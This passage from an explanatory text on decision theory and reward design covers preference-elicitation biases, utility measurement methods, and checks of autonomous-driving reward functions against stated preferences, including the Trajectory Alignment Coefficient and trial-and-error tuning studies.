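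Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether careless answers could produce these numbers. Their model assumed that each participant truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, but sometimes misreports that preference, at separate rates when choosing and when pricing. The frequencies of the four combinations of choice and price then determine p(1 − p), which cannot exceed 0.25, but the three experiments gave values between 0.27 and 0.315. The closest possible fit is p = 0.5, which would make the two kinds of reversal equally common. In the experiment with real money, however, 32 per cent of all responses reversed in favour of the long shot and 5 per cent in favour of the safe bet.

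Their explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and then adjusting downwards too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. In the first experiment, participants priced the long shots $3.56 above their average payment and the safe bets 7 cents below theirs.

One student in the third experiment chose the safe bet over the long shot all three times. Lichtenstein and Slovic's record of his interview shows that he priced the safe bet at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. A trader could exploit him by selling him the long shot for 550 points, exchanging it for the safe bet he prefers, and buying the safe bet back for 400. He would then have no bet and 150 fewer points, and the trader could repeat the same trades.

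The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran their own experiments in 1979, hoping to discredit the finding as it applied to economics. They found more reversals with real bets than with imaginary ones. After choosing the safe bet, participants priced the long shot higher about 70 per cent of the time when real money was at stake, and a little over half the time when it was not. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also report reversals among gamblers at a Las Vegas casino.

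Practice seems to reduce preference reversals more than money does. *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox, 1996) studied repetition, feedback, market trading and incentives, and Collins and James (2015) credit the study with reducing the number of reversals. A client who answers each question once, without feedback, gets no such practice.

### Two methods, two curves

A designer can fix the probability and vary the certain outcome, for instance by asking what sum the client finds as good as an even chance of 200 euros or nothing. A standard gamble varies the probability instead. Both methods should produce the same utility curve.

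*Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions* (Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker, 1981) re-examines 28 utility curves that two other researchers had collected from five studies. When participants stated a sure amount, 13 of the 17 curves were cautious about gains above a target and 16 were risk-seeking below it. The typical pattern reversed when participants stated a probability, with 8 of the 11 curves risk-seeking above the target and 9 cautious below it. Different people took part in different studies, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the method from differences between the people.

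Hershey and Schoemaker removed that problem in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (1985) by asking the same people both kinds of question. Suppose a client says that 80 euros for certain is as good as an even chance of 200 or nothing. The designer later asks what chance of 200 euros would be as good as 80 for certain. A consistent client must answer one half, whatever the shape of the utility curve. A client who treats an even chance as if it were 40 per cent should still give that answer, because the same distortion applies both times. Hershey and Schoemaker found serious inconsistencies in all four of their experiments.

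Hershey and Schoemaker favour the explanation that the client's reference point shifts. When the designer fixes the 80 euros and asks for a probability, the client starts to treat the money as already theirs. The gamble then looks like a chance to gain 120 euros or lose 80. Most people weigh losses more heavily than gains, so the client asks for a better than even chance, and the designer records too high a utility for 80 euros. They also considered random error, anchoring and regret, among other explanations. Each can bias the answers, but none alone produces the pattern Hershey and Schoemaker found.

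*Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions* (1982), the published version of the earlier work, identifies four choices that matter besides the one between a sure amount and a probability: which probabilities and prizes the designer uses, whether gains and losses appear together, whether the client takes on a risk or gives one away, and how the designer describes the situation. A follow-up, *Bias in Utility Assessments* (1989), found that the size and even the direction of the bias depend on the gamble, and that suggesting a number to the client can change both. So a designer can't correct the bias by subtracting a fixed amount from every answer.

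### Repairing the measurements

One approach is to ask questions that the known distortions affect less. When one option is certain, its attraction makes the measured utility curve depend on the probabilities the designer used. *Lottery Equivalents* (1986) therefore removes the certain option and has the client compare lotteries with lotteries. The client still has to understand the probabilities in the lotteries.

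Wakker and Deneffe (1996) got around this with the trade-off method, described in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*. In one of their experiments, participants imagined investing abroad before an election that either of two candidates could win. The sums are in thousands of marks.

1. The existing investment pays 80 if candidate 1 wins and 100 if candidate 2 wins. A new investment pays only 10 if candidate 1 wins. The participant states how much it would have to pay if candidate 2 wins to be equally attractive. A group of 13 finance researchers answered 215 on average.
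2. The designer replaces the 100 in the existing investment with the participant's own answer and repeats the question. The researchers' average was now 345.
3. Two more rounds gave averages of 503 and 709.

In every round, the new investment pays 70 less if candidate 1 wins, and the participant names the gain under candidate 2 that makes up for it. The gain from 100 to the first answer therefore has to be worth as much as the gain from the first answer to the second. If w is the weight the participant gives to a win by candidate 2, and x₁ and x₂ are the first two answers, then

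w[u(x₁) − u(100)] = (1 − w)[u(80) − u(10)]

w[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = (1 − w)[u(80) − u(10)].

The right-hand sides are the same, so u(x₁) − u(100) = u(x₂) − u(x₁). The designer doesn't need to know w, which can be an accurate probability, a distorted one or a private guess about a foreign election, provided it stays the same from round to round. If 100 has utility 0 and the fourth answer has utility 1, the answers in between have utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The researchers' steps grew from 115 to 206, so an extra mark was worth less to them at higher amounts.

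Wakker and Deneffe then compared the three methods by asking participants to choose between operations that would leave them with different numbers of years to live. They set the utility of six years to 0 and the utility of the fourth trade-off answer, which averaged 31.5 years, to 1. If the participants had maximised expected utility, the two columns of years would match and the last column would repeat the first.

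| Utility | Years, by the trade-off method | Years, by asking for a sure amount | Utility of the trade-off years, by asking for a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.3 | 10.1 | 0.535 |
| 0.50 | 17.0 | 15.2 | 0.698 |
| 0.75 | 23.1 | 21.4 | 0.875 |

Asking for a probability more than doubled the measured utility of about eleven years of life. For money, it raised the measured utility from 0.25 to 0.358, and the difference between the trade-off method and asking for a sure amount was too small to rule out chance. But the trade-off answers aren't necessarily the true ones. Participants always gave them first, the stakes were imaginary, and the medical results cover 41 of 54 participants, since some misunderstood the questions, left them unfinished or found that no number of years would make the last pair of operations equal. Each answer also feeds into the next question, so an early mistake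 affects every later answer.

Another approach keeps the familiar questions but corrects people's answers. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, regard expected utility as the right rule for calculating a decision, but use prospect theory to describe how people answer the questions. In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's model of choice, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, weigh losses more heavily, and distort probabilities.

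The correction for losses shows the idea. Suppose the client treats the certain outcome, with utility u, as the reference point. The gamble then offers a gain of 1 − u with probability p and a loss of u otherwise. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated that losses count about 2.25 times as much as gains. At the break-even point,

p(1 − u) = 2.25(1 − p)u, so u = p / (p + 2.25(1 − p)).

For the three average probabilities in the table, this formula gives utilities of 0.34, 0.51 and 0.76, which are much closer to the trade-off values. Bleichrodt and colleagues also correct for distorted probabilities. Using the 1992 estimates for that correction too changes the utilities to 0.31, 0.42 and 0.61, and the last one is then further from the trade-off value than it was before any correction. These are rough calculations from averages, but they show how much the utilities depend on the estimates a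 designer borrows from other people's experiments.

In Bleichrodt and colleagues' experiment, the corrections removed the discrepancy between asking for a probability and asking for a sure amount. This is good evidence that the discrepancy has a regular cause, but weaker evidence that the corrected utilities are right, since two methods can agree on a wrong value. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend the corrections as a fallback for cases where the designer can't sit down with the client and resolve the inconsistencies together.

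### When the client gives a different answer

Suppose a taxi operator's break-even probability for a ten-minute delay was 0.83 last week and is 0.75 today.

The operator may have a stable preference but report it imprecisely. The designer should then ask several times and average the answers. If single answers vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average of 25 independent answers has a standard deviation of 0.01. Some preferences seem stable enough for this. In *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error*, people judged air pollution policies by cost and by effects on illness and deaths, and their direct assessments of the outcomes hardly changed over two weeks.

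Stable answers can still be biased. The student who chose the safe bet three times also priced the long shot higher all three times, so his preference reversed consistently. If the operator has a stable preference and the method distorts it, asking the same question again reproduces the error. The designer has to use a different method and then work out which answer to correct. Averaging the two answers does not solve the problem. If the trade-off value of 0.25 in the medical experiment was right, averaging it with 0.535 gives a value that is still too high by about 0.14.

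Calling an answer biased assumes that the client had a preference before anyone asked. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argues that people often form their preferences while answering, and that the method of asking affects what they form. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students described something like this when he explained that his view of the long shot had changed during pricing because he was no longer comparing it with another bet. If the operator forms preferences this way, neither 0.83 nor 0.75 is a mistake, and the designer's choice of question helped produce both. More measurement won't settle which to use. The designer can instead show the operator both questions and how the taxi would act on each answer, then ask the operator to adopt one as a policy. The function then represents a decision the operator made with the designer's help, so the designer should also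 record how they reached it.

Constructed preferences are probably less common for familiar choices and for choices where one option is clearly better. For example, people already prefer arriving on time to being in a collision before any interview. The difficulty is greatest for trade-offs people seldom think about, such as how much delay they would accept to avoid a small risk of injury, and a designer most needs to know those trade-offs.

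The operator may also have no preference between the options, even after thinking about it. One of Wakker and Deneffe's 54 participants said he couldn't answer their medical questions at all. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the mathematician and game theorist Robert Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. He showed that without it a client can still have a weaker kind of utility function. Whenever the client prefers A to B, A has the higher expected utility, but A can also have the higher expected utility when the client has no preference between them.

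Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, replace the single function with a set of functions, U, and recover an exact match:

A ≽ B exactly when E_A[u] ≥ E_B[u] for every u in U.

Suppose the utility functions in the operator's set give the ten-minute delay every value from 0.7 to 0.9. The alternative is a road that leads either to arriving on time or to a missed flight. If the chance of arriving on time is 0.95, every function ranks the road above the certain delay, and if the chance is 0.6, every function ranks it below. At 0.8 the functions disagree, so the operator has no preference. If the designer still insists on an answer, the operator may reasonably pick the road today and the delay tomorrow. Averaging such answers would give the delay a single utility of around 0.8, and an optimiser would then treat a road with a 0.81 chance as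 definitely better than the delay.

A designer can test whether an operator is indifferent or can't compare the options by making one option slightly better. An indifferent operator will take the certain delay once it comes with a one-euro refund. An operator who can't compare the options will usually still be unable to choose, because one euro doesn't help to weigh ten minutes against a missed flight. The test isn't conclusive, since someone with a definite but imprecisely felt preference may hesitate too. If the operator really can't compare the options, the designer should keep the range from 0.7 to 0.9 instead of trying to narrow it.

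### Whether people correct themselves

If people regard their inconsistent answers as mistakes, a designer can recover a usable function by pointing out the conflicts. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried this with 11 of the 14 students who had played for real money. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did after hearing how a trader could take their points. Two refused, insisting that their original answers reflected how they felt. But the interviewers became more and more directive with anyone who resisted, so some of the nine who changed may have given in without agreeing.

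In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Slovic and Tversky gave people the Allais choices, showed them written arguments both for and against the independence principle to avoid one-sided pressure, and let them choose again. Most of those who had violated the principle kept their choices. These people may not have grasped the argument for independence, but Slovic and Tversky took seriously the possibility that they had understood it and disagreed.

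In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked participants, with money at stake, which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, and then had them choose between lotteries. Participants whose choices broke an axiom they had endorsed could revise the choices, drop the axiom or leave both unchanged. Many wanted to follow the standard axioms and revised their choices to fit them.

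The two results are compatible because Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had just endorsed the rule, which gave them a reason to follow it that Slovic and Tversky's participants lacked. A rule can also look more attractive in the abstract than it does once people see what it requires in a particular case. Still, Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants could give up the rule instead of changing their choices, so their revisions are better evidence of a mistake than changes made under questioning. A designer should therefore show the operator the conflict and accept any of the three responses.

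If an operator understands the conflict and still keeps both Allais choices, no utility function over the three prizes fits them. The designer can sometimes find a function that fits by describing the outcomes in more detail. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than winning nothing in a lottery that was always likely to pay nothing. If that disappointment has a utility of −0.2 and one million has a utility of 0.9, option A is worth 0.9 and B 0.899, while D is worth 0.1 and C 0.099, so both choices fit. But the list of outcomes grows, since each prize may need a separate value for every option the operator turned down to get it. And if the designer may split outcomes without limit, almost any set of answers will fit some function, so the designer can no longer learn much from a good fit about what the operator will prefer next.

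## Checking a proposed function against stated preferences

A designer who has written a utility function by hand can test it against the client's preferences. This takes far less work than measuring the function from scratch, because the designer needs only a few comparisons and can pick ones the client finds easy. It's also quicker than training an agent and judging the function by how the agent behaves. That can take days, and bad behaviour may come from the function or from the learning. Knox and colleagues describe two such checks, which need only arithmetic, and apply them to self-driving cars.

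### Ordering and indifference

An ordering check tests whether the function ranks two trajectories, A and B, the same way the client does, using a pair the client can rank. The client should prefer B to A exactly when G(B) > G(A), where G is the return. A single failure proves the function is wrong, provided the client's preference is genuine. How serious the error is depends on how strongly the client feels about that pair.

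Suppose a designer gives a self-driving taxi 10 points for completing a trip, 0 for staying parked, and −50 for crashing halfway. The operator likes the completed trip best and the crash least, so the function passes the ordering check on all three pairs.

However, the order of the three trajectories doesn't settle how much risk the taxi may take. For that, the designer needs an indifference check, which compares a safe option with a risky one that can end well or badly. The designer calculates the probability of success at which the function gives both options the same expected return. For the taxi,

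10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, so p = 5/6.

The function therefore ranks driving above staying parked as long as the taxi crashes on fewer than one trip in six. At the break-even point, the taxi completes five trips for every crash. If each trip is 10 km long and crashes happen 5 km into a trip, the taxi crashes once every 55 km, a rate no operator would accept.

The calculation is a standard gamble in reverse. The designer starts from the utilities, works out the probability they imply, and compares it with the risk the client would tolerate. People often answer questions about gambles inconsistently, so it helps that the designer can infer the tolerated risk from what people do instead. For example, drivers sometimes stay at home in severe weather, and governments license some drivers and ban others.

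The designer can also start from the tolerated risk and solve for the penalty. Suppose the operator will accept one crash per million kilometres. The taxi then has to complete 99,999.5 trips of 10 km for every trip that ends in a crash halfway. If a crash costs C points, the function breaks even there when

C = 10 × 99,999.5 = 999,995.

So the crash should have a return of about −1,000,000. The designer's −50 was too small by a factor of 20,000, though it looked severe next to a reward of 10.

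Knox and colleagues also suggest setting such numbers by expressing every attribute in money. Government agencies already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per life. If a point is worth $1 and a completed trip is worth $10, a crash that kills one person should have a return of −11.6 million. The function then breaks even at one such crash per 11.6 million kilometres. This is stricter than the operator's standard of a million kilometres, but it covers only fatal crashes.

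### Nine published driving functions

Knox and colleagues ran both checks on reward functions from research on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. They reviewed 19 publications, including every one they could find from a leading robotics or machine-learning conference or journal and some from respected venues that specialise in autonomous driving. They arbitrarily chose ten for close study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run, so they wrote to the authors for missing details. A collision appeared to be impossible in one of the ten tasks, which left nine functions to check.

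"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" estimates the returns that nine reward functions give for staying parked, crashing halfway through a drive and completing it. Seven of the nine give the crash a higher return than staying parked.

The function published in 2017 with CARLA, a driving simulator, can score a crash above staying parked. It gives the car 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed it gains. It deducts 0.00002 points for total collision damage and 2 points for swerving completely into the other lane. On a one-kilometre route at 60 km/h, a car that crashes halfway earns about 500 + 3 − 2 = 501 points, while a parked car earns nothing. A function from 2019 has a larger collision penalty of 10 points, but a car travelling at 5 metres per second earns that back in about a fifth of a second.

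All seven functions still rank the completed drive highest, so a car that can reach its destination safely gains nothing by crashing. The error matters when the car can't drive safely, because each function then ranks setting out and crashing above staying parked.

These estimates depend on assumptions about routes and speeds, and Knox and colleagues often had to assume a one-kilometre route. But route length makes little difference to the ordering. By their figures, less than three seconds of good driving is enough for the crashing car to score higher than the parked one under all seven functions. They also left out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. Including it would be unlikely to correct the ordering, because discounting shrinks a penalty at the end of a drive more than the rewards before it. A fairer objection is that one of the seven functions was written for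 a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply. The functions also date from 2017 to 2020, so the results describe research from that period, not the cars now on the road.

The other two functions passed the ordering check but did badly on the indifference check. One was for crossing intersections. By Knox and colleagues' estimates it gives 0.8 points for a successful crossing, −1 for standing still until time runs out, and −10.1 for crashing halfway. It breaks even at

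p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.835,

which means a crash on about one crossing in six. Each crossing is only about 20 metres long, so this amounts to one crash every 0.11 km. The other function, for driving among pedestrians, breaks even at one crash every 1.02 km.

As a benchmark, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of a drunk teenager. They took the rate for American drivers aged 16 and 17, who crash more often per kilometre than any other age group, and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of how much being drunk raises the risk. None of the nine functions required safer driving than that. Even under the strictest, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would be acceptable. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because a kilometre of intersections or crowds is probably more dangerous than an average kilometre, but that is unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

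Researchers may have a reason to keep collision penalties small. Suppose a taxi early in training earns 10 for each trip without a crash, but crashes on one trip in ten. With a penalty of 50, its expected return from driving is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it keeps driving and can improve. With a penalty of 1,000,000, the expected return is −99,991, so the taxi learns to stay parked and never gets the practice it needs.

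Knox and colleagues reply that the taxi has learned something true, because it isn't yet safe enough to drive. They say the designer should change the training and leave the objective alone. For example, the designer can start training from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The early leniency is a form of reward shaping, and since it's temporary, it doesn't affect what the finished policy is supposed to achieve. This is a good answer in principle, but the paper leaves testing it to future research.

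The ordering and indifference checks are two of eight sanity checks in the paper. Three more require only a careful reading of the function:

- A function may leave out something the client cares about, such as the comfort of passengers.
- It may count the same thing twice. Separate penalties for collisions and for repair costs both include damage to the car.
- It may reward a way of driving instead of a result.

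Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications rewarded or penalised habits such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, or changing lanes. A seemingly sensible penalty for changing lanes can discourage the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of these 13 publications were among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely, and none of the eight explicitly separated these rewards and penalties from the real objective. The remaining checks cover loopholes that trained agents exploit, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions of the problem.

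### A score for many comparisons

An ordering check gives a yes or a no, but a designer with several drafts may want to know which comes closest to the client's preferences. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. The client compares a set of trajectories or lotteries, the designer works out how the function ranks the same pairs, and the coefficient measures how well they agree:

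σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

Here P is the number of pairs that the client and the function rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the function, and Y is the number tied only for the client. The formula is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of rank correlation. It gives 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. If there are no ties, it equals the share of pairs ranked the same way minus the share ranked in opposite ways.

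The paper's own example uses the same three returns as the taxi: 10, 0 and −50. It adds a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of a completed trip and a 10 per cent chance of a crash, which has an expected return of 4. The function therefore ranks the completed trip first, then the lottery, then staying parked, then the crash. A client would probably put staying parked above the lottery. That is the only disagreement among the six pairs, so

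σ = (5 − 1) / √(6 × 6) ≈ 0.67.

If the crash had a return of −90 instead, the lottery would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as staying parked. The disagreement would become a tie, and the coefficient would rise to 5 / √(6 × 5) ≈ 0.91.

The coefficient depends only on rankings, so the arbitrary scale and zero point of a utility function do not affect it. Potential-based reward shaping can also leave it unchanged. In this kind of shaping, the designer assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a long run these additions cancel out, apart from −Φ of the starting state. Two runs with the same starting state therefore shift by the same amount and stay in the same order. Shaping can reverse the order of runs that start in different states, so the designer should compare runs that start in the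 same state.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between reward functions. They gave 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners a small grid world where an agent looks for food and water. The agent can't eat while it's thirsty, and its goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger. The participants saw a domain expert's ranking of 12 runs, then picked the reward function in each pair that seemed to fit the expert's preferences better. Each participant did this with three levels of help.

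| What participants saw | Chose the function that trained better agents | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The two functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| The functions and their coefficients | 93% | 1.96 |
| The same, plus a chart of where the rankings differed | 95% | 1.83 |

Without the coefficient, more than half of the participants did no better than guessing. They also took longer on average, but that difference wasn't statistically significant, and the recorded times don't include the time spent ranking the runs.

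The task favoured the coefficient in two ways. The "expert" was a formula that ranked runs by the number of steps without hunger, so its preferences were perfectly consistent, and the same formula decided which function was better. The choices were also clear-cut, since in 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse function averaged fewer than 2 steps without hunger, compared with about 30 or more for the better one. The study is good evidence that practitioners can miss a very large difference when they only read the functions, and that the coefficient helps them see it.

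In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder task of tuning a function themselves. The task used Lunar Lander, a simulation where a spacecraft has to touch down on a landing pad. Participants chose eight weights for things such as progress towards the pad, tilt, engine use, crashing and landing safely. One of the researchers played the client and compared 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants watched 15 of those pairs. All participants could see the return that their current weights gave to each clip, so they could run the ordering checks themselves. Six also saw the coefficient.

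Agents trained on those six participants' functions landed on the pad in 63 per cent of runs, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. The six also reported a workload about 30 per cent lower. The difference in landings was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were very small. The 20 per cent came entirely from one participant, whose function worked almost every time, while the other four functions never produced a landing on the pad.

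Adjusting the weights was still slow. Participants did it 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it, so Muslimani and colleagues looked for ways to learn the weights automatically.

The individual results also show that the coefficient is only loosely tied to an agent's behaviour. One participant's function scored 0.68 but its agents never landed on the pad, while agents using another function, which scored 0.62, landed there every time. The coefficient measures agreement across all kinds of runs, including comparisons between two failures. A trained agent's behaviour depends more on which runs the function ranks highest and whether the agent can find them. For instance, one participant gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. That function scored 0.73, but its agents reached the pad in only 17 per cent of runs. They got no guidance until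 they first landed safely, and a safe landing beside the pad may have earned just as much. The published results don't separate these explanations.

Even a rough score can save work when training is slow. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, a top-level agent takes about ten days to train on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes many reward functions for this game, and a version of the coefficient is used to decide which are worth training. The system starts with no comparisons, so it cannot filter functions this way in the first round. Later comparisons come from a second AI model that reviews video and driving data from the trained agents. A high coefficient then means that the function matches this second model's comparisons, which may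 differ from the client's preferences.

### What a perfect score leaves open

Suppose again that the operator tolerates one crash per million kilometres, and that the designer tries four different returns for a crash. The table shows the coefficient for the four options in the earlier example, then for a longer list that includes a trip with a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing. Such a trip is about a hundred times riskier than the operator allows, so the operator would rather leave the taxi parked.

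| Return for a crash | Coefficient, four options | Coefficient with the 1-in-1,000 trip added | Function breaks even at one crash per |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 55 km |
| −100 | 1 | 0.80 | 105 km |
| −10,000 | 1 | 1 | 10,005 km |
| −1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000,005 km |

With the four original options, any penalty above 90 gets a perfect score. Adding the extra trip reveals that a penalty of 100 is too low, but not that a penalty of 10,000 is too low, even though it still allows about a hundred times too many crashes. A score below 1 can also mislead. The penalty of 100 scores 0.80 even though it allows more than 9,000 times as many crashes as the operator would accept, because the coefficient counts every pair equally. The designer could bring the score closer to 1 by adding pairs that any sensible function ranks correctly.

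Checking a function against a finite list of comparisons can prove that it has an error, but it can rule out errors only for the pairs on the list. The designer can change the value of any trajectory that isn't on the list without affecting the result. The taxi's function could award a million points for blocking the ambulance bay and still pass every comparison that doesn't involve the bay.

The 2026 paper by Muslimani and colleagues makes a related distinction between two sets of functions in its mathematical appendix. The first contains those that match every comparison the client has made. The second contains those that would also match, with probability 1, any further comparison drawn from the same source. A function can belong to the first set without belonging to the second, and even a function in the second may not match the client's preferences about trajectories that the source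 never produces.

A designer who is willing to assume more can learn more from each comparison. Suppose everything in the taxi's function is right except the crash penalty C. If the operator would rather leave the taxi parked than accept a probability q of crashing on a trip, then

C > 10(1 − q)/q,

and if the operator would accept that risk, C must be smaller than this. An operator who rejects a risk of 1 in 50,000 but accepts 1 in 200,000 has narrowed C to between 499,990 and 1,999,990. Both answers are necessary. If the designer asks only about risks the operator rejects, an infinite penalty passes every check, and the taxi never leaves the garage.

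A designer therefore has to choose comparisons with particular errors in mind. The table gives four examples, based on problems that Knox and colleagues discuss.

| Error in the function | A comparison that reveals it |
|---|---|
| The crash penalty is too small | Staying parked, or a trip with a small risk of crashing |
| Passenger comfort is missing | Two punctual trips, one of them with violent braking |
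| Every kilometre of progress earns the same credit | Always stopping halfway, or completing half the trips and cancelling the rest |
| Changing lanes costs points | Staying next to an erratic driver, or moving over |

The third error is easy to miss because comparing single trips doesn't reveal it. Knox and colleagues say they would much rather use a taxi service that cancels half its trips and completes the rest than one that always drops them halfway to work. But if the function rewards the taxi for the proportion of the route it covers, both services average one half, so they tie. The function still ranks single trips reasonably, with a completed trip first, a half-finished trip second and a cancelled trip last.

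A random sample of ordinary trips is a poor substitute for cases like these. If a taxi crashes once in 100,000 trips, a sample of a dozen will almost certainly contain no crash, so it won't test the crash penalty. Muslimani and colleagues recommend including different kinds of runs. For the grid world, they took runs from agents at different stages of training, so the client would see poor, middling and good performances.

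They also tested how many runs are enough by calculating the coefficients of 54 reward functions from 1,200 runs, then repeating the calculation with smaller samples to see whether the functions came out in the same order. The average rank correlation with the full set was 0.83 for 12 runs, 0.93 for 25 and 0.98 for 100. This is encouraging for clients with limited time, since 12 runs make only 66 pairs, while 1,200 make more than 700,000. But all the runs came from the same kind of partly trained agent, in a world of just 16 cells. If those agents never behave in a certain way, even the full set misses that behaviour.

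The designer can write extra cases by hand, but only for errors that someone has thought of. Training an agent on the function can produce unexpected cases, because the agent looks for whatever earns the highest return.

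## Adjusting the function by watching what the optimiser does

Most designers look for mistakes in a function by optimising it and watching the result. They write a first version, let the optimiser find a policy for it, see how the policy behaves, change the function and optimise it again. Researchers jokingly call this "graduate student descent", according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of programs that automate the loop.

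Watching the optimiser can reveal errors that checks on paper miss, but better behaviour after an adjustment doesn't prove that the function is closer to what the client wants. The adjustment may only have made the function easier for one particular optimiser to work with.

### Choosing weights in control engineering

Control engineers often tune cost functions this way. One of their standard tools, the linear-quadratic regulator, minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort over time. If the system is linear, a known formula gives the exact best policy, so the designer only has to choose the weights.

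Suppose a taxi is y metres from the centre of its lane and steers back with a sideways acceleration of u metres per second squared. Its cost is

∫ (q y² + r u²) dt,

where q and r are the weights. Bryson's rule, named after the control engineer Arthur Bryson, gives a common starting point, which is to make each weight one divided by the square of the largest acceptable value. If the operator accepts a deviation of up to 0.5 metres and an acceleration of up to 1, then q = 1/0.5² = 4 and r = 1/1² = 1. A deviation at its limit then costs as much per second as an acceleration at its limit.

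Under the best policy, this simplified car accelerates towards the centre at √(q/r) times the deviation, with a second term that damps the sideways speed. A taxi that starts half a metre off centre, with no sideways speed, begins with an acceleration of 1, exactly the operator's limit. Suppose the designer watches a simulation, finds the movement too abrupt and raises r to 16. The taxi now drifts back too slowly, so the designer settles on r = 4.

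| Version | q | r | Acceleration at the start | Time to reach the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson's rule | 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.4 s |
| Second attempt | 4 | 16 | 0.25 | 4.7 s |
| Final choice | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 3.3 s |

Only the ratio of q to r affects the policy, because multiplying both by the same number just rescales the cost. Bryson's rule sets that ratio from two limits the operator stated separately. The operator never said how much deviation they would accept for a smoother ride. The designer chose the final ratio based on what they liked in the simulation.

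The squares are there so that the formula can be used. They penalise a deviation of one metre four times as much as one of half a metre, in either direction, even if a cyclist is riding a metre to the left and there is nothing to the right. This fits LaValle's remark that people mostly write cost functions without regard to the theory. Still, the method works well enough for keeping a car in its lane, because the designer can see most of what matters within a few seconds. Since the formula finds the exact optimum, any odd behaviour must come from the cost function or the model of the car.

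### Trial and error in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning rarely offers an exact formula for the best policy, and a learning algorithm may stop far short of it. A designer who sees bad behaviour therefore can't tell at once whether the function or the learning caused it.

Designers still use the same loop. When Knox and colleagues wrote to driving teams, eight explained how they had designed their reward functions. All eight had written a weighted sum and adjusted its weights or attributes by hand until the trained car satisfied them. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92 per cent of the 24 expert practitioners surveyed had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function.

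The loop catches some errors. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving research, and suggest that designers had probably noticed any such loopholes and removed them by tuning the reward. A milder problem remained in a racing game, whose designers said the car didn't follow the best line, partly because its reward kept it in the centre of the track.

Booth and colleagues tested whether a function that works with one learning algorithm also works with another. They used Hungry Thirsty, the food-and-water world also used in the research on the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Food is in one corner and water in another, with walls between them. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and on each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. As before, the true measure of success is the number of steps without hunger.

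A reward function for this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. For the first experiment, Booth and colleagues gave each number one of nine values from −1 to 1 and discarded functions that plainly reward endless drinking, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each function with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. They ranked the functions by how many steps the agents spent without hunger during training. They then changed either the discount factor or the learning rate, which controls how strongly each new experience affects the estimates, and ranked the functions again.

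A second experiment compared Q-learning with PPO, A2C and DDQN, three algorithms that use neural networks. These take longer to train, so Booth and colleagues used only 107 functions, all written by experts in another part of the study.

| Settings compared | Number of functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
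| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

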